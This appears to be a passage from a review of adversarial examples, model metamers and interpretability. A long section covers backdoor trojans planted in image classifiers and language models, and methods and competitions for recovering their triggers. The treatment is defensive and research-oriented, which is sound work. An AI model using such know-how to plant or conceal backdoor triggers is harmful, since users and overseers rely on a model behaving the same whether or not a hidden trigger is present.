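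The effect is real but very small. With a budget of 2, people's choices in this last experiment matched the networks' 52% of the time, as they would if people perceived the difference in 4% of trials and guessed in the rest. A network not used in the attack matched 85.3% of the time, equivalent to perceiving the difference in 71% of trials. When participants named single images, they made relatively few errors even at a budget of 16. In the terms Engstrom and colleagues used for networks, this is evidence that people are sensitive to the perturbations, but not that they rely on such patterns to recognize objects.

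It is also unclear which part of the perturbation people respond to. Goh found that perturbations against ordinary networks contain weak traces of robust features, which could produce a bias of a few percentage points. Another experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues is consistent with this. They perturbed photographs with a convolutional model and with a self-attention model, which compares distant parts of an image directly, and asked 396 people which version looked more like the target class. People tended to choose the self-attention version. Its perturbations contained more edges, and the difference in edge strength weakly predicted people's choices (correlation 0.16). Part of what looks like noise may therefore be faint changes to contours, which people already use to recognize objects.

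### Guessing the label that a network gave

Other optimized inputs contain no ordinary object. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people abstract patterns, produced by an evolutionary algorithm, that the network AlexNet confidently classified as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Participants tried to guess the network's label, and 98% of them did better than chance when choosing between that label and a random one. When they chose among all 48 labels in the set, 88% did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to which labels networks will assign.

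These percentages count people, however, and say little about how often each person agreed with the network. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that someone guessing among 48 labels for 48 images gets one right on average. Anyone with two matches therefore counted as agreeing with the network, as did half of those with exactly one. By that method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the network. They recalculated the results as the average share of images on which people chose the network's answer:

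| Images and choices | Participants | Chance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, network's label or a random one | 200 | 50% | 74.2% |
| Abstract patterns, network's first or second choice | 200 | 50% | 61.6% |
| Abstract patterns, all 48 labels | 200 | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| Images like television static, matched to a label | 200 | 12.5% | 29.0% |
| Handwritten digits with altered pixels, nine other digits | 200 | 11.1% | 16.0% |
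| Photographs with a small altered patch, two labels | 200 | 50% | 73.5% |
| Computer-rendered objects with altered surfaces, two labels | 400 | 50% | 59.6% |

Overall agreement between people and the model is above chance in every task, but much of it comes from a few images. One of the 48 patterns plainly shows a chain-link fence. For 21 others, agreement in the 48-label task was at or below chance.

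Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using broad cues such as colour to rule out unsuitable labels. One image contains a fluorescent orange curve that the network calls a volcano. A person choosing between "volcano" and several random labels may well pick "volcano", but a lighter, a missile and a table lamp can also contain an orange curve. When 100 people chose among such competing labels for ten images, they agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Another 100 people who saw random alternatives agreed 49.8% of the time.

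The researchers picked the competing labels by hand to be tempting, so some fall in agreement was inevitable. But the network had those labels and nearly a thousand others available, and it still classified the image as "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. The orange curve helped people narrow the choice, but something in the image was enough for the network to settle on one label.

People could not match other adversarial images to the networks' labels. Dujmović and colleagues used gradient optimization against AlexNet and a ResNet-18 to make images that look like static, then asked participants which of three images best matched a named class. Participants chose at chance level, and no single image was matched significantly more often than chance. A further experiment used 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike with high confidence. Given competing labels, people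 agreed with the networks slightly less often than guessing would predict. Agreement among networks is therefore a poor guide to whether people will see the same class in an image.

### Images that match inside a network but not to the eye

The studies above test whether changes that affect a network's response also affect people's. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) instead tests whether changes that leave a network's response unchanged leave people's unchanged too. A system is invariant to a change if its response stays the same, as when people recognize a dog in both dim and bright light.

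They started from noise and adjusted it until its activations at one stage of the network matched a photograph's, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done to build the robust set. The result is called a "model metamer" of the photograph. All later stages receive the same activations, so the network also gives the metamer the same label as the photograph.

People often could not recognize metamers from standard networks. In one experiment, 22 participants sorted photographs and metamers from five networks into 16 categories, where guessing would be correct about 6% of the time. Their accuracy was lower for metamers made from later stages of the networks, and close to chance for the last stages. Another 21 participants did no better with five networks trained on larger datasets. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for two speech-recognition networks, where 20 listeners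 tried to match each metamer to one of 793 words.

A network can have unrecognizable metamers even if its features are meaningful. Suppose one stage recorded only the average brightness of a photograph. Shuffling all the pixels would produce a perfect metamer that no one could recognize, although everyone understands brightness. The metamer shows what the stage discards. Similarly, a direction in the activations might respond to fur in every natural photograph and also to some kind of noise that no camera produces. The metamer would expose the response to noise, but "fur" would still be a good description of what the direction tracks in photographs.

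Recognizable metamers are also weak evidence that a model's features are human-like. Feather and colleagues note that a model that copied its input would pass their test perfectly, since its only metamer is the original image. To call a feature human-like, we would want evidence that it changes when people see a relevant difference and stays the same when they don't.

Much of the mismatch was specific to individual networks. Other networks generally failed to recognize late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50, and people's accuracy on a model's metamers correlated closely with other networks' accuracy. A strange-looking metamer therefore often reflects one network's particular invariances rather than invariances that networks share.

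In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) found a similar gap by changing a photograph as much as required while keeping the network's label correct. At the largest change tested on CIFAR-10, the attacked network still labelled every image correctly, but a second network recognized only 48.5%. Random noise of the same size lowered the second network's accuracy further, to about 15%, so the optimized images had kept some recognizable structure. Most of the evidence comes from this second network because the pilot with human observers had five participants. Adversarial training did not prevent the attack.

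### Why perturbations from robust models look meaningful

An attack on an adversarially trained network often produces something a person can recognize. A dog might acquire the outline of a bird. The 1,000-input example suggests why. Tiny changes to the weak inputs no longer fool a robust classifier, so an attack has to make a large change to the one strong input. Similarly, if the robust patterns in photographs are large shapes and strong contours, an attack on a robust network has to alter those.

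Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured how adversarial perturbations affect the way people categorize images. Online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories, so guessing gives about 11%. The perturbations had an ℓ2 norm of up to 30, which would change each pixel value by about 20 on a scale of 0 to 255 if spread evenly over the image. When the attack used a suitable robust network, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal, and people chose the attacker's target 60% of the time. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

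At this budget, "adversarial example" no longer fits well, because if most people now see a bird, the correct answer has arguably changed. The experiment is better evidence of which patterns the robust network uses than of human mistakes.

Some researchers think adversarial training teaches a network features like those of human vision. Others think it only makes the network less sensitive to fine detail, so that perturbations come out smooth and people find shapes in them. Smoothness alone can hardly explain why people pick the intended animal out of nine. Feather and colleagues tested the smoothness explanation more directly with metamers. When they penalized roughness while generating metamers from an ordinary AlexNet, people recognized more of them, but still fewer than those from an adversarially trained AlexNet. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not give the benefit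 of adversarial training.

Robustness is not a good measure of likeness to human vision. Among 25 adversarially trained models, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.31 between robustness and how well people recognized the metamers, which was not significant. They also compared two modified AlexNets that withstood attacks about equally well. One had filters that prevent fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns when the network shrinks an image, and the other had a first stage modelled on the visual cortex. People recognized the filtered network's metamers much more often. Something in adversarial training makes features more recognizable, but a network can become robust without acquiring such features.

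*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) tested pairs of robust models on images synthesized to make each model almost certain of a different class. When 60 people judged the images, their agreement with each of the four models was no better than chance, although their answers predicted one another's well. The design partly explains the low agreement, because an answer that matches one model counts against the other. Still, the result shows that robust models can confidently contradict each other on images that people interpret consistently, so the models cannot all have learned the features that people use. It does not show that all four are equally bad on ordinary photographs.

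The patterns that robust models emphasize can still be useful to people. In *L-WISE* (2024), novices learned unfamiliar categories by studying images that a robust model had enhanced, starting with the easier ones. They then classified unmodified test images more accurately than people who had trained without these aids. The gain came from the enhancement and the ordering together, but it suggests that at least some of the emphasized patterns belong to the categories, because patterns that adversarial training had merely imposed on the images would not help people classify unmodified ones.

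### Small parts of ordinary visible features

Perturbations from ordinary networks might also be related to visible features, even when they look like noise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) proposed that many non-robust features respond to small parts of larger, robust patterns. For example, a network might recognize dogs partly by the texture of the nose, which covers so few pixels that a small change can add or remove it. An attacker could scatter faint traces of that texture across a picture of a cat, and a person would see only noise. Springer and colleagues call such features entangled with robust ones, and distinguish them from dataset artefacts unrelated to visible shapes.

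To test this, they trained networks on random-label and fixed-label sets like those of Ilyas and colleagues, then tested the networks on images rebuilt in the same way as the robust set, where supposedly only robust features predict the class. If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, a network trained with random labels should score at chance, and one trained with fixed wrong labels should score below chance.

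| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21–23% | 24–31% |
| Fixed wrong | 11–14% | 22–24% |
| Guessing, with equally large classes | 10% | 11% |

The ranges cover test images from several robust networks. The fixed-label results matter more, because a leak of robust features cannot explain them. On CIFAR-10 they are barely above chance, but still higher than the hypothesis of unrelated features predicts. The fixed-label network had also learned little that could transfer, since its accuracy on ordinary test photographs was only 21.9%.

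The ImageNet-9 result looks stronger, but its nine groups have the same names as those of Restricted ImageNet. If they are as uneven, a network could beat 11% just by answering "dog" often. A more serious problem for both datasets is that images rebuilt from robust networks still contain non-robust features, as Crawford and colleagues concluded in 2026. The tested networks may have recognized those features instead of parts of robust patterns.

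Springer and colleagues also found that targeted attacks transferred far better when the attacked network was slightly robust, with an adversarial training budget of about 1/16 in the ℓ2 norm. An ordinary network recognized 79.9% of images rebuilt from such a network, but only 58.3% of those rebuilt from another ordinary one. Slight robustness thus seems to make a network rely more on patterns that other networks share. This is consistent with entanglement, but the shared patterns could simply be robust ones. Entanglement therefore remains a plausible explanation for some non-robust features, but there is no good estimate of how many.

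### Invisible, meaningless and non-human patterns

Invisible, meaningless and non-human are different properties of an adversarial pattern, though people often treat them as one. Visibility depends largely on the pattern's strength and the viewing conditions. The static-like images that Dujmović and colleagues used were clearly visible, yet no one could match them to a class. In the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, changing pixel values by at most 2 steps out of 255 still slightly influenced people's choices. Visual acuity alone therefore does not explain why people and networks respond differently.

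Whether people can make sense of a pattern depends on how it is presented. If Springer and colleagues are right about the dog's nose, a pattern that looks like static in a perturbation would make sense once an investigator found where it occurs in photographs. Observers' failure to recognize a perturbation therefore shows only that the pattern is hard to interpret in that form.

"Non-human" is the most defensible of the three descriptions, as long as it refers to how much weight people and networks give a pattern. They share some sensitivities, but a perturbation that completely changes a network's answer shifts human choices by only a few percentage points. Calling the patterns entirely foreign to human vision, or unreal, would go too far. Many birds, for example, have four types of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that most people cannot, but those contrasts are still properties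 of the feathers.

A predictive pattern may also be an artefact, meaning a regular pattern that arises from the way an instrument or method processes its input, rather than a straightforward property of the object. When engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding smooth waves together, the sum overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is, but it gives the wrong value for the signal at that point. It could help someone time heartbeats but would mislead someone measuring the heart's voltage.

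Some non-robust features could be artefacts of this kind. A network's filters might turn real differences between photographs into internal patterns whose form depends mostly on the filters. Such a pattern could appear in response to photographs of frogs reliably enough for a new network of similar design to learn from it. The success of the relabelled datasets therefore does not rule out artefacts, and an artefact would not be a bug in the sense of an accident of one training run. Discarding it could lose useful information, but treating it as a property of frogs could lead to false conclusions about them.

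People cannot settle whether a pattern is an artefact, because they can miss real patterns and see illusory ones. Comparing methods that process the same data in very different ways is a better test for both artefacts and bugs, but it is hard to know which design choices to vary.

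## Planted triggers as a test of recovered features

Nobody has a full list of the patterns that an ordinary network uses, so researchers can't check an optimized input against one. Some researchers therefore plant a pattern themselves. They train a network to give a specific wrong answer whenever a chosen trigger appears. For example, the network might learn to label any photograph containing a fork as "cicada". This planted link is called a trojan, or backdoor. Someone who doesn't know the trigger then optimizes images towards the answer "cicada" and shows the results to other people. If they can name the fork, the method has recovered a pattern that changes the network's answer.

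### Attacks that have to look like objects

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, has argued since 2021 that adversarial inputs are interpretability tools. Most methods for explaining a network analyse how it handles inputs from an existing dataset. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that these methods can't reveal a failure whose cause is missing from the dataset. If the cause is in the dataset, looking at the network's errors may work as well. An optimizer can search for adversarial inputs without an example of the failure. Casper also considers it good evidence for an explanation if someone can use it to fool the network.

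The difficulty is that most optimized images look like noise. Casper, Max Nadeau and Gabriel Kreiman therefore developed "robust feature-level adversaries", which use an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers (a latent code) into a realistic picture. The attack searches for a code whose picture makes a classifier choose the target class when pasted into other photographs. In simplified form, it solves

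max over z of E[ log p_t( x with T(G(z)) pasted in ) ]

Here z is the latent code, G the generator, T a random change such as resizing, x a random photograph and p_t the classifier's probability for the target class t. Changing one number in z alters shapes or colours over much of the picture, so the search can hardly produce static. The patch is plainly visible, unlike a perturbation with a small budget.

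The generator also creates a new problem, because people will probably see an object in the patch whatever the classifier responds to. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such a patch could work through the visible object or through some hidden motif, and that finding out which requires further tests.

### Twelve trojans in one image classifier

To find out which methods recover real triggers, Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

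| Trigger type | Example | How often the four triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch: a small picture pasted into the photograph | A smiley face gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style: the whole photograph redrawn in another texture | Elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural object: something already in the photograph | A fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style triggers worked on any photograph. Each of the others worked only on photographs of one class, so finding it meant identifying both the trigger and the class. For example, a strawberry trigger made the model label a red wolf as a "goose".

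The natural-object trojans are the most realistic, because an ordinary ImageNet network learns to associate forks with food much as this one learned to associate them with cicadas. These trojans are also much weaker, probably because a photograph that includes a fork contains plenty of evidence for its usual label.

### Why an edge detector rivalled most saliency methods

Saliency methods score each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to the network's output. Casper and colleagues tested 16 of them on an easy version of the task, in which the images already contained a patch trigger and the method only had to highlight it. They scored each method by the correlation between its map and a mask that was 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere.

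The team compared the 16 methods with an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image and uses no information from the network. Only five methods did somewhat better than the detector on average, and only occlusion, which covers one region at a time and measures how the output changes, did so consistently.

The edge detector succeeds because a smiley face or a green star has strong contours, so an edge map picks it out even though the map contains nothing about what the network uses. Many saliency methods rely on gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change to each pixel, and this can be very different from the effect of removing the whole patch. The scoring would also penalize a map that correctly marked only the smiley's mouth, because it leaves out the rest of the patch. Occlusion removes whole regions and so suits both the trigger and the score, but it is known to struggle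 with very small features, very large ones and sets of several features. The result is therefore stronger evidence that highlighting the right object doesn't make a map trustworthy than it is for using occlusion everywhere.

### Looking for the trigger among real photographs

The remaining tests used methods that create or find triggers without any example of one. Seven of these methods came from earlier work. One was TABOR, a method from security research that reconstructs a compact trigger. Four were versions of feature visualization, which optimizes an image to activate a chosen unit. The other two optimize a patch to paste into photographs, either pixel by pixel (an "adversarial patch") or through a generator, as described above.

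Casper and colleagues added two methods. One, RFLA-Gen, retrains the generator itself so that it produces a whole range of effective patches. The other is SNAFUE, short for "search for natural adversarial features using embeddings", which replaces synthetic patches with pieces of real photographs:

1. It makes ten synthetic patches with the generator-based attack.
2. It runs these and about 265,000 natural images through the network and records the penultimate-layer activations of each.
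3. It picks the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of a synthetic patch, leaving out any for which the network already ranks the target class in its top ten.
4. It pastes these 300 into test photographs and keeps the ten that most increase the network's confidence in the target class.

A photograph of a cat that fools the network is easier to interpret than a synthetic patch that resembles a cat, because no optimizer has altered the photograph's pixels. SNAFUE found, for instance, that photographs of cats make an ordinary ImageNet network mistake envelopes for cartons, and that photographs of young children make it mistake tandem bicycles for tricycles. It also reproduced, without human help, all nine successful ImageNet attacks of this kind that the team knew of.

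The method works best between classes that the network already confuses. Across 5,000 such pairs, 6.9% of the selected images fooled the network at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of pieces cut from photographs of the target class. Between clothing and traffic objects, only one of 1,000 selected images did so. The ten selected images can also share several features. In one case they shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and nobody could tell which of these mattered.

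When Casper and colleagues added the four actual patch triggers to the collection of natural images, SNAFUE included the right one in its final ten in only two cases. A method can therefore find images that work and still miss the one that the network was trained to respond to.

### How often people named the trigger

The team then ran ten surveys, one for each of the nine methods and one that combined them all, with 100 different people in each. For every trojan, participants saw ten images from the method and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table averages the published rates by trigger type.

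| Method | Patch | Style | Natural object | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualization, inner units, waves | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Feature visualization, target class, waves | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Feature visualization, inner units, small network | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Feature visualization, target class, small network | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
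| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Generator-based patch | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Retrained generator (RFLA-Gen) | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

"Waves" means that the optimizer built the image by adding waves together, and "small network" means that it adjusted a small network that generates the image. Both target-class versions optimize for the same output of the same classifier, but people named the trigger 12% of the time with one and 37% of the time with the other. Whether an optimized image is recognizable therefore depends heavily on how the optimizer builds the image, so an unrecognizable result is weak evidence that the network has learned something unrecognizable.

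More reliable triggers were not always easier for people to identify. Natural objects were the weakest triggers, but with the three best methods, people identified them 71–80% of the time. Style triggers worked at least 82% of the time, but even with TABOR, the best method for them, people identified them only 27% of the time on average. A generator that draws objects is well suited to finding a fork, but not a texture that covers the whole photograph. The comparison between trigger types isn't exact, though, because participants chose among words for natural objects and among pictures for the other triggers.

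In 26 of the 108 combinations of method and trojan, at most 5% of people chose the right trigger, well below the rate for guessing. In the most striking case, 98% of people identified the fork trigger from the generator-based patch images, but only 1% did from the images made by RFLA-Gen, a closely related method. Images that lower the rate this far must have steered people towards other options, so someone using such images to investigate a real network could become confident in the wrong answer.

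High success rates can also mislead. TABOR's images looked essentially like random noise, yet 45% of people correctly picked jellybeans, one of the style triggers, from eight options. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise merely looked more like jellybeans than like the other options. An investigator without that list could not have named jellybeans from the images.

### The 2024 competition

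The benchmark became the basis of a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four new entries. One, RFLA-Gen2, beat the earlier best of 49%. Like RFLA-Gen, it retrains a generator, but it also looks for classes that the trojaned network confuses and a clean network does not.

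Competitors could also use any method to try to identify four secret natural-object triggers. These triggers worked only 18–40% of the time. The column headings give each trigger and the label it produced.

| Method | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
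| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

TextCAVs got all four right without optimizing any image. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to turn a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's activations. It then measures how quickly the score for "drum" rises along that direction, and looks for words to which the trojaned network is much more sensitive than a clean one. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks it only third of the four new entries on the main task, in which crowdworkers had to recognize the original 12 triggers. Its output seems to have been more useful to its developer than to untrained people.

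Both methods that found all four secret triggers compared the trojaned network with a clean one. That comparison filters out the features the network had learned before anyone planted the trojans. An investigator who wants to know what an ordinary network has learned has no such network to compare it with, and would not want to filter those features out.

SNAFUE's errors show why the filter helps. Barrels look like drums, and boxing gloves often appear with punching bags, so both answers may reflect real associations that the network learned from ordinary photographs. The benchmark counts them as mistakes because they are not the planted ones. Prototype Generation, a form of feature visualization, had the same difficulty because maximizing the target class's score tended to bring out strong natural features and obscure the trojan.

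FEUD, which ranked second on the main task, reconstructs a trigger by optimization, then describes it in words and redraws it with an image generator. Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024) includes a caption for the fork trigger that mentions a fork on a plate, but its caption for the apple trigger is "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands". Both captions clearly describe believable pictures, so nobody could tell which one to trust without the answer key.

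Between them, the 2023 and 2024 methods helped people find every patch and natural-object trigger. None reliably revealed the style triggers.

### Prompts that produce the output but miss the trigger

The clearest test for language models is the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023. The organizers planted 1,000 trojans in each of two models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, using ten text triggers for each of 100 target texts. Competitors received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

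Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, report two scores. Both use BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many short word sequences two texts share. The output score compares what the model writes after an optimized prompt with the planted target. Recall compares the prompts themselves with the planted triggers. For one target it is

(1/|Y|) · Σ_{y in Y} max_{x in X} BLEU(x, y)

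where Y is the set of planted triggers and X the set of submitted prompts. Each planted trigger thus gets credit for the submitted prompt that comes closest to it.

| Search method | Output score | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| UAT | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

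All of these methods use gradients to choose tokens. In this competition, finding an input that works was almost a separate task from finding the planted trigger. The winning team's prompts produced the planted texts almost perfectly, but their recall was no better than random sentences in the style of the known triggers would achieve, which is between 0.14 and 0.17 through accidental overlaps. ARCA had a much higher output score than UAT but a lower recall.

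Recall would also be low for a prompt that captured a trigger's meaning in different words, so the score may miss some partial successes. A more basic obstacle was that when competitors started a search at a planted trigger, the optimizer could often find a nearby prompt that was better at producing the trigger's own output. A search for the best input would therefore not necessarily stop at the planted trigger. The organizers reduced this problem in the final models but did not remove it.

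A prompt that differs from the planted trigger could still produce the target text in two ways. It might activate the planted link by another route, or it might force the model to write the text without using the link. Output scores can't distinguish these cases. One could run the same search on the model from before the planting and check whether the prompts it finds work equally well. Maloyan and colleagues suggest using differences between the original and altered models to isolate the intended triggers, but the objectives they tried did not succeed.

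### Later tests, and triggers that are wider than planned

Some later methods do recover planted phrases. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) report reliably reconstructing the true triggers, "unlike many recent works". Their search builds a phrase token by token and avoids candidates whose activations resemble those of ordinary examples of the target class. Their task is easier than the 2023 challenge because the model chooses among classes instead of writing free text. In a case study from *BadLLM-TG* (2026), one language model reconstructed another's trigger by trial and error, but the trigger was only two letters long.

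*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that looks for candidate triggers in text the model memorized during training. Models with trojans tend to memorize the examples that planted them, so the scanner gets a model to reproduce some of this text, extracts recurring strings, and tests which ones change the model's outputs and attention as triggers do. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger for most of six models planted with a more varied behaviour, writing insecure code.

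The candidates come from the training examples, so they are much more likely to contain the real trigger than strings an optimizer generates. But these candidates are available only if the model has memorized its training examples, and they would not help with a feature a model learned gradually from millions of texts.

The scanner's developers also found that inputs other than the exact planted trigger can set off the planted behaviour. When they tested random parts of a five-token trigger, a single token was enough about half the time in the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model often responded to three or more tokens, while a third model was less susceptible. Some models also responded to text with a similar meaning to the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than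 the planted trigger elicited the harmful responses.

The gap between the two scores is harder to interpret because the model may have learned a broader trigger than the one used in training. If a model responds to one punctuation mark in a longer trigger, a method that returns only that mark describes the model more accurately than one that returns the whole string, yet it gets a lower score for matching. The planted text is therefore an imperfect standard for judging partial matches. The 2023 result is still bad, since its best prompts matched no better than random sentences.

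Inputs can also point to the trigger without setting it off. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a reference model to copy a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts where the two still differ. One of their trojans responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, but not to the topic alone. Trigger prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses that should not set it off scored 3.7 above. An investigator could therefore notice the topic without seeing the planted behaviour. The researchers made sure the test pool contained prompts related to the triggers, so the result does not show how often an investigator would find such prompts by chance.

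### Planted links and learned ones

Success at finding trojans predicts success at finding ordinary features only if the two are alike. Casper and colleagues warn that planting a trojan tends to create a strong association, which may make it much easier to find than a real fault. The natural-object triggers partly ease this worry, since they worked less than half the time and people still named them. But each is still one object tied to one label, whereas a classifier may recognize a cicada by many weak cues at once.

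Studies of how models process planted triggers have mixed results. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, examined models in which a trigger switches the output from English to another language. They compared the ten attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between tokens) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. The overlap scores correspond to between three and six shared heads, so the trojan reuses some of the heads involved in ordinary language choice. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that, in an 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger's signal travels through the middle layers at right angles to the direction that normally represents language. The two findings are compatible because the same heads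 can carry information along different directions. They suggest that a trojan can produce the same behaviour as a learned feature by an unusual route.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on models from the same family. Removing selected features suppressed the language switch, and activating features associated with the trigger could switch the output on ordinary prompts to the other language, mainly French. These interventions are stronger evidence than a working prompt because they test the internal pathway directly.

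A trojan can also be easier to find if the model processes its trigger in an unusual way. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that, in models with a fixed planted output, there was almost no attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately. Their scanner uses this sign, along with memorized text and unusually predictable output. A method that relies on such signs may become very good at detecting trojans without getting better at finding what an ordinary model has learned.

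Some learned shortcuts behave like trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes "natural trojans", which nobody planted, such as a network's habit of associating cows with grass. The report, which covers a US government programme, concludes that searching backwards for a trigger was arguably the most successful way to detect trojans, although it regards large language models as an unsolved problem. The programme mainly aimed to determine whether a model contained a trojan, and a substitute for the real trigger can be enough for that. Explaining the model requires the real trigger, and for natural trojans there is no planted trigger to check the result against.

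The image benchmark also tests only triggers that people can see and name, a limit that better methods cannot remove. Casper and colleagues chose such triggers deliberately, because they wanted to test tools for human oversight. The patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled photographs are faint and have no names, so even a method that recovered every fork and smiley face might give people no way to recognize those patterns.

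## Inputs optimized to activate one internal unit

An attack on a classifier changes the pixels to raise the score of a label. The same procedure can raise any other number that the network computes, including the activation of a single unit deep inside it. This is activation maximization, and researchers call the resulting pictures feature visualizations. Starting from random noise, the optimizer looks for

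x* = argmax over x of f(x)

where f(x) is the unit's activation for image x. In a convolutional network, a "unit" usually means a channel, which applies one small filter at every position in the image, and f is the average over those positions.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) published images optimized to activate each channel of GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as Inception-V1. They argued that optimization separates what causes a unit to respond from what occurs alongside the cause. For example, if a unit responds to dogs' eyes, the photographs that activate it most will show whole dogs. An image optimized from noise can leave out the rest of the dog, because adding it would not increase the unit's activation.

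### How the optimizer's settings shape the picture

Without further constraints, the method produces fine-grained noise that strongly activates the unit. Olah and colleagues considered this noise closely related to adversarial examples. They did not fully understand its origin, but part of it seems to come from layers that shrink the image by skipping positions, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. To get recognizable pictures, researchers add priors, which are assumptions about what an image should look like.

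A smoothness prior penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image at each step. This removes noise but also weakens real edges. Another approach shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at random before each step. A pattern then keeps growing only if it tolerates small movements, because one that works only at an exact pixel position gains in one step and loses in the next. In the 2017 pictures, each of the 2,560 steps shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and changed its scale by up to 5%.

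Fourier coordinates work differently. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad to fine, so the optimizer can adjust the strength of each wave instead of each pixel. Write the contribution of wave k as s_k·c_k, where s_k is the wave's typical strength in photographs and c_k is the number that the optimizer adjusts. If g_k is the slope of the unit's activation with respect to that contribution, the slope with respect to c_k is s_k·g_k. A gradient step of size α therefore changes the contribution by

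α · s_k² · g_k

In photographs, waves ten times finer are roughly ten times weaker, so this optimizer changes them a hundred times more slowly. (The 2017 pictures were made with a method that evens out step sizes, which brings the ratio closer to ten.) The same images maximize the activation as before, but the activation was still rising when the optimizer stopped, so the picture depends on which patterns grew fastest.

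Fur in such a picture may mean that the unit responds to fur, or that it responds more to some finer pattern that the settings suppressed. In the trojan benchmark of Casper and colleagues, the way the optimizer built the image strongly affected how often people could name the trigger. The relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues suggest that photographs contain useful fine patterns, so suppressing these patterns may hide what the unit responds to.

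An optimized picture can also be accurate but incomplete. Optimizing a picture to activate one GoogLeNet unit produced the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When Olah and colleagues generated several pictures for the unit that were optimized to differ from one another, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mainly responds to fur texture. The photographs that activated it supported this interpretation, and included one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

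### Whether the pictures help people predict a unit

If a picture explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit responds to new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with Inception-V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw synthetic or natural images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Natural images helped them more than synthetic ones in the main experiment, which had ten participants, and a second experiment with 23 gave the same ranking.

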